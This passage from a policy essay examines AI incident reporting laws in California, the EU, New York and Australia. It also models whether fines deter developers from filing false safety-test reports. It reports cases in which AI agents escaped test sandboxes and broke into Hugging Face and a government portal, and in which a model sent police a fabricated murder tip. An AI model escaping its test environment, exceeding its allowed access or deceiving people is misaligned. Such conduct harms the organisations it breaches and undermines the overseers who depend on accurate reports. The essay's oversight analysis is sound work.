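*Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to both the delay and the use of a public mailbox. But OpenAI had not missed a legal deadline. According to *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (The Express Tribune, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that notifying the government was at their discretion, and both said they would welcome a law requiring it.

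Anthropic's case in Philadelphia took about as long. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the city's police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder while performing example tasks on random web pages. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police system had flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached detectives. The police called the delay "unacceptable" but did not say that Anthropic had broken a reporting law. California's SB 53 almost certainly did not require a report, because the tip injured nobody.

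KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion into its systems days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests.

| Incident | Who discovered it | When authorities learned of it | Did a law require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal, 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | 10 September, by email | No |
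| Anthropic model's false police tip, 18 July | Anthropic, on 28 September | 7 October | Apparently not |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face | Public from 16 July; OpenAI's role public from 21 July | Not in California; OpenAI notified the EU |
| Anthropic models in three organisations' systems, from April | Anthropic, by 24 July | Public from 30 July | Not in California |

### Why California's law did not apply

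According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, a state official confirmed at a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, which mostly requires actual harm. KQED adds that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That is debatable, because the exclusion is for tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking.

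The harm requirement was deliberate. A bill analysis from the California Legislature lists it among the amendments that narrowed SB 53 before it passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This limit is reasonable because a small office could not read thousands of minor reports. But an incident in which a model escapes a test and breaks into another company is more serious, and it gives a regulator direct evidence about the model's abilities and the developer's precautions, which a test report also describes.

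Australia now plans to require AI incident reports. Its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the Medicare breach, although Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) notes that the one on reporting only asks the government to "consider" a mandatory, time-limited duty. Albanese has promised a regulator that can test models and impose large penalties, with legislation due in 2027. A parliamentary inquiry has also called for independent experts inside the leading companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

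### Deadlines don't help if nobody is looking

Most of the delay in these cases came before the company knew about the incident. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the Medicare breach and at least another 29 to report it. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip and nine to report it.

California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident. If that rule had covered both incidents, Australia would have been notified roughly two weeks earlier, but Philadelphia would not have been notified any sooner. Under New York's 72-hour limit, Australia would have been notified about 26 days earlier and Philadelphia six days earlier. A developer that never searches its records would never have to report anything under either rule, so a reporting duty needs to come with a duty to search those records.

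OpenAI's announcement of its role in the Hugging Face break-in prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began two days after the announcement and had found three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, argued in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught them. That is hard to prove, but the first search did miss an incident from January, which Anthropic found in August while preparing transcripts for METR.

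When one developer reports a new kind of incident, a regulator could tell the others to search their own records for the same thing and report back by a fixed date, even if they find nothing. The regulator would then have a written answer from each developer, which it could later prove false if the developer had left out an incident.

Victims are a less reliable source. Of five victims, only Hugging Face raised the alarm. Services Australia had not noticed the breach of its portal, the Philadelphia police had not noticed that their tip came from a model, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had detected its models. SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents to the state, as the law firm O'Melveny notes, but a victim must first realise that an AI model was involved.

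An incident also can't prove that a test report was false. If Tarn's model broke into a real company a month after Tarn had reported forty failures, those failures might still be genuine. The regulator would have good reason to demand the transcripts, but the attack would already have happened.

### Researchers, journalists and other governments

Outside researchers can find problems quickly when the evidence is public. They noticed within days that Meta's advertised Llama 4 score came from a different version of the model. In February 2026, days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53 with the model. The group compared the model's system card with OpenAI's safety framework and argued that the framework called for safeguards that OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework's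 wording was ambiguous. Outsiders can use published documents in this way to check whether a company keeps its promises, but they could not have found Tarn's second network because Tarn published nothing about it.

Researchers invited by a company can see more, but the company can limit what they investigate. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood Research's report on the Hugging Face break-in covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report therefore could not show when OpenAI should have known, which a regulator would need to establish before punishing a company for reporting late.

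Journalists sometimes uncover undisclosed incidents. Reuters connected OpenAI to agents that had taken over a German website in May, but it published the story months later.

Another government may learn of a problem first. The EU authorities received a notification about Hugging Face that California's law did not require. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that some unintended actions by the company's models had affected federal, state and local government websites, and that the company had briefed the White House and each agency. Whether other governments hear of such problems depends on what officials are allowed to share. California's yearly report on incidents must leave out trade secrets and anything that would compromise cybersecurity or national security, according to the statute as reproduced by CounselStack.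 Regulators elsewhere would probably learn more from a direct agreement to exchange notices.

### Employees who know about a missing test

An employee could reveal a missing test before the model hurts anyone. Employees have been an important source of information about wrongdoing in other industries. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied frauds that came to light at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, and found that employees exposed 17 per cent of them, compared with 10 per cent for auditors and 7 per cent for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator.

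SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees for telling the authorities or their managers about a breach of the law or a serious danger from a catastrophic risk, but it protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier draft also covered contractors, but the legislature removed them. Winshell (2025) criticises these late changes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

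At Tarn, the law would protect a safety engineer who ran the attacks on the second network, but not a contractor who built the network or an accountant who noticed the bill for it. The accountant could still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected violation, because a misleading statement about catastrophic risk is a violation. The lack of protection for contractors is the more serious gap, particularly as developers often hire outside firms to build tests.

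The EU's whistleblower directive is broader, protecting contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. It has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The AI Office also has a confidential reporting channel. It is less clear how much this would help an engineer in San Francisco, who might need an American court to reverse a dismissal. New York's general labour law covers contractors and former employees, while Illinois's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected violations.

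Legal protection doesn't remove the financial risk of speaking up. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements let it cancel a departing employee's vested shares if the person criticised the company. It dropped those terms after a journalist revealed them. The SEC, by contrast, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects in large cases. A similar share of California's maximum fine of $1 million would be $100,000 to $300,000, well below OpenAI's average stock award of $1.5 million per employee. A reward that small would persuade few people to risk their careers, although some will report a danger without any reward.

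### Penalties for false or incomplete information

The EU can impose the largest fines. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission may fine a frontier developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the developer supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a formal request, or refuses access to a model. The Commission only has to prove that the developer was negligent, not that it lied.

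California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which lawmakers cut from $10 million. The ban on false statements also covers how a developer manages catastrophic risk and whether it follows its framework, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. One missing test could therefore lead to several violations, unless the law's good-faith defence applies. New York's amended law sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027, so nobody can have broken them yet.

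By early December 2026, no regulator appeared to have fined a developer for a false or incomplete security test report. California's attorney general had announced an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI in August. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes demands from 15 states. An AI safety group has also sued OpenAI. These cases are mainly about the break-in and OpenAI's precautions, so they may not test the rules on false reports. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

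A European merger case shows how a regulator can punish a false report. In 2014 Facebook told the European Commission, which was reviewing its purchase of WhatsApp, that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. Two years later WhatsApp announced that it would start linking them. The Commission concluded that automatic matching had been possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. In 2017 it fined the company €110 million but did not reopen the merger. The Commission found out because Facebook eventually used the ability it had denied having, and a false report about an AI model could easily be exposed in the same way.

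### Whether the fines are large enough

The simplest way to judge a fine is to multiply it by the chance that a company will have to pay it:

expected fine = probability of discovery × fine

Suppose regulators discover one false report in ten. A fine of $1 million then costs a dishonest developer $100,000 on average.

Now suppose Tarn has a worldwide turnover of $10 billion. The EU's maximum fine would be $300 million, with an expected cost of $30 million, or 300 times as much. The Commission would probably impose less. Facebook's fine was about 0.4 per cent of its turnover, and the same share of Tarn's would be $40 million, with an expected cost of $4 million.

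Whether any of these fines is large enough to deter Tarn depends on what it gains by cheating. Suppose reporting the second network would delay its new model by four weeks, and the model will bring in $1 billion a year. The delay would cost Tarn about $77 million in revenue. This overstates the loss, since Tarn would avoid some costs and some customers would wait. California's fine would be too small even if Tarn were certain to be caught. The EU's maximum fine would outweigh the gain only if the Commission caught more than about one in four false reports.

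| Fine on Tarn | Expected cost at 1 in 10 | Expected cost at 1 in 3 |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation: $1 million | $100,000 | $333,000 |
| EU, at Facebook's share of turnover: $40 million | $4 million | $13 million |
| EU maximum: $300 million | $30 million | $100 million |

The one-in-ten figure is an assumption, because nobody has measured how often regulators discover false reports about AI. Dyck, Morse and Zingales later estimated that about one-third of frauds at large American companies come to light. They used the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, after which closer scrutiny of its former clients revealed frauds that might otherwise have stayed hidden. The rate for AI could be lower, because fewer outsiders can check a company's tests than investors read its accounts.

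### What the simple sum leaves out

A company may lose more from being unable to sell its product than from a fine. The AI Act lets the Commission order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, though not as punishment for a false report, and they were unavailable for 19 days. A withdrawal of the same length would cost Tarn about $52 million in revenue from its new model. With a one-in-ten chance of discovery, the expected cost would be $5.2 million, more than fifty times the expected cost of California's fine.

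Lawsuits can cost a developer money on top of any fine. Volkswagen's diesel scandal cost the company over €30 billion, including compensation and car buybacks. If Tarn's model harmed someone, evidence that Tarn had hidden a test result would help the victim show that the company had known about the danger. Hiding a result is therefore riskier than a comparison of fines suggests, at least when the model later causes harm that somebody can trace to it.

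The effect on reputation is harder to predict. In 2008, Jonathan Karpoff and colleagues studied American companies that the authorities had pursued for misleading investors, and estimated that the damage to their reputations cost them over seven times as much as the legal penalties. But an earlier study by Karpoff and others found that companies that broke environmental rules lost little beyond the legal costs. One likely explanation is that fraud hurts the people a company does business with, while pollution mostly hurts strangers. If Tarn hid a hacking result, its customers might stop trusting its other claims, or they might not care about a danger to someone else's network.

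Other factors make the expected penalty smaller. A regulator that discovers a false report still has to prove its case. If it succeeded half the time, California's expected fine would fall to $50,000. Larger fines can lead companies to hide evidence more carefully, which lowers the chance of discovery. The manager who decides to leave out a test may get a bonus for releasing the model on time, while the company pays any fine years later. Australia is considering criminal law changes for serious misconduct, including an offence of failing to prevent it.

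Penalties can also discourage companies from admitting mistakes. Suppose Tarn's new head of safety discovers the missing test a year later. If Tarn confesses, it will pay the full $1 million fine, but if it keeps quiet, it will pay $100,000 on average. If the fine were its only concern, Tarn would be better off confessing only if the regulator offered a discount of more than 90 per cent. Regulators would have good reason to offer one, because much of what governments learned about the 2026 incidents came from the companies themselves. The discount should end once an investigation has started, and developers should have to hand over the original records to claim it.
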